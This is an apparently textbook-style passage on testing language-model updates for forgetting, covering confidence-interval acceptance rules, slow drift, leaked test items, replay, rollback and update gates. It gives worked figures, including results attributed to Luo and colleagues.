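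A stricter rule accepts an update only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy excludes a fall of more than, for example, 5 percentage points. A small test then leads to rejection because its interval is too wide. An update that leaves accuracy unchanged at 40% has an 80% chance of passing if each model answers about 1,500 separate items. The developer has to choose the margin, because a fall of 5 points may be acceptable for rare words in fiction but not for rare drug interactions.

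### Slow drift and leaked items

A series of updates can greatly reduce accuracy on rare cases even if every update passes its test. If accuracy falls by 1 point each time, it drops from 40% to 20% after 20 updates. Detecting a single fall from 40% to 39% would take about 37,500 items per model in an unpaired test. The developer should therefore compare each new model with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. After five updates, a test with 1,470 items would probably detect the total loss of 5 points.

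Trying many candidates also weakens the test. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of an update, each of which lowers accuracy on rare cases by 5 points and has a 20% chance of passing the test anyway. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. The developer can get a fairer result by testing the chosen version on a second set of items used only for that version.

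Test items can also leak into the training data. A developer may reuse test questions as prompts, or the model may reproduce questions it memorised during pretraining. Suppose true accuracy on rare cases falls from 40% to 20%, but a quarter of the rare test items have leaked and the new model has memorised their answers. Its score is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 20%, or 40%, so the test shows no change.

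Searching the training data for long word sequences from the test will find exact copies but may miss paraphrases. Test items written after the last update can't have leaked into its training data, but they may be harder or easier than the old items. To compare the old model and the updated one fairly, the developer has to run both on the new items, which means keeping the old model's weights.

### Replay and rollback

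*Replay* means mixing material from earlier tasks into the training data for a new one. In the example with two weights, adding the old data point was enough to prevent forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports a similar benefit for a transformer with 2 million parameters that learned first to add, reverse and sort numbers, and then to do modular addition.

If the original data are no longer available, the model can generate the replay material itself. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the current model answers prompts from earlier tasks, and the developer adds the highest-scoring answers to the next training set. The model already assigns these answers high probability, so training on them alone changes the model little. But when training on the new task shifts the model, these answers pull it back towards its previous version.

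Self-generated replay can preserve only what the model still produces, and a small replay set can easily miss rare cases. Selecting the highest-scoring answers may also favour easy prompts. The method pulls the model towards its latest version, so it can't undo a slow drift that began several updates earlier. Real examples of rare cases avoid these problems, provided the developer saved them before the model began training on its own outputs.

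Regular exposure to real text also helped in the test-time training experiment. Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real ones. Only 6% of the harm remained when the real chunks were evenly spaced, compared with about 60% when they came in bursts, because the model then had longer periods of training only on its own output.

*Rollback* means returning to saved weights after an update fails its test. It restores lost skills completely but also removes whatever the model learned since the save. When Luo and colleagues reset the weights every eight chunks, they eliminated 94% of the damage but kept only 44% of the benefit the model could gain from real text. A developer also has to discard the data that the faulty model generated, because the experiment with saved streams showed that degraded text can harm another model that trains on it.

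Testing each update before keeping it reduces the need for rollback. *STABLE* (2025) adds such a test to SEAL, so the system can reject or shrink an update that would cause too much forgetting. Luo and colleagues tested a similar method, which keeps an update only if it doesn't increase the loss on an independent passage of real text. With this method, the 125-million-parameter model's final gap from the control fell from 3.01 to 0.07.

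However, the gate accepted only 22 of 936 updates in those streams, so the model was learning almost nothing from its own text. On a stream of real text, the gate accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model did slightly better than it did when every update was kept. The gate checks only the average loss on one passage for each update, so it could still accept an update that damages a rare skill the passage doesn't involve.
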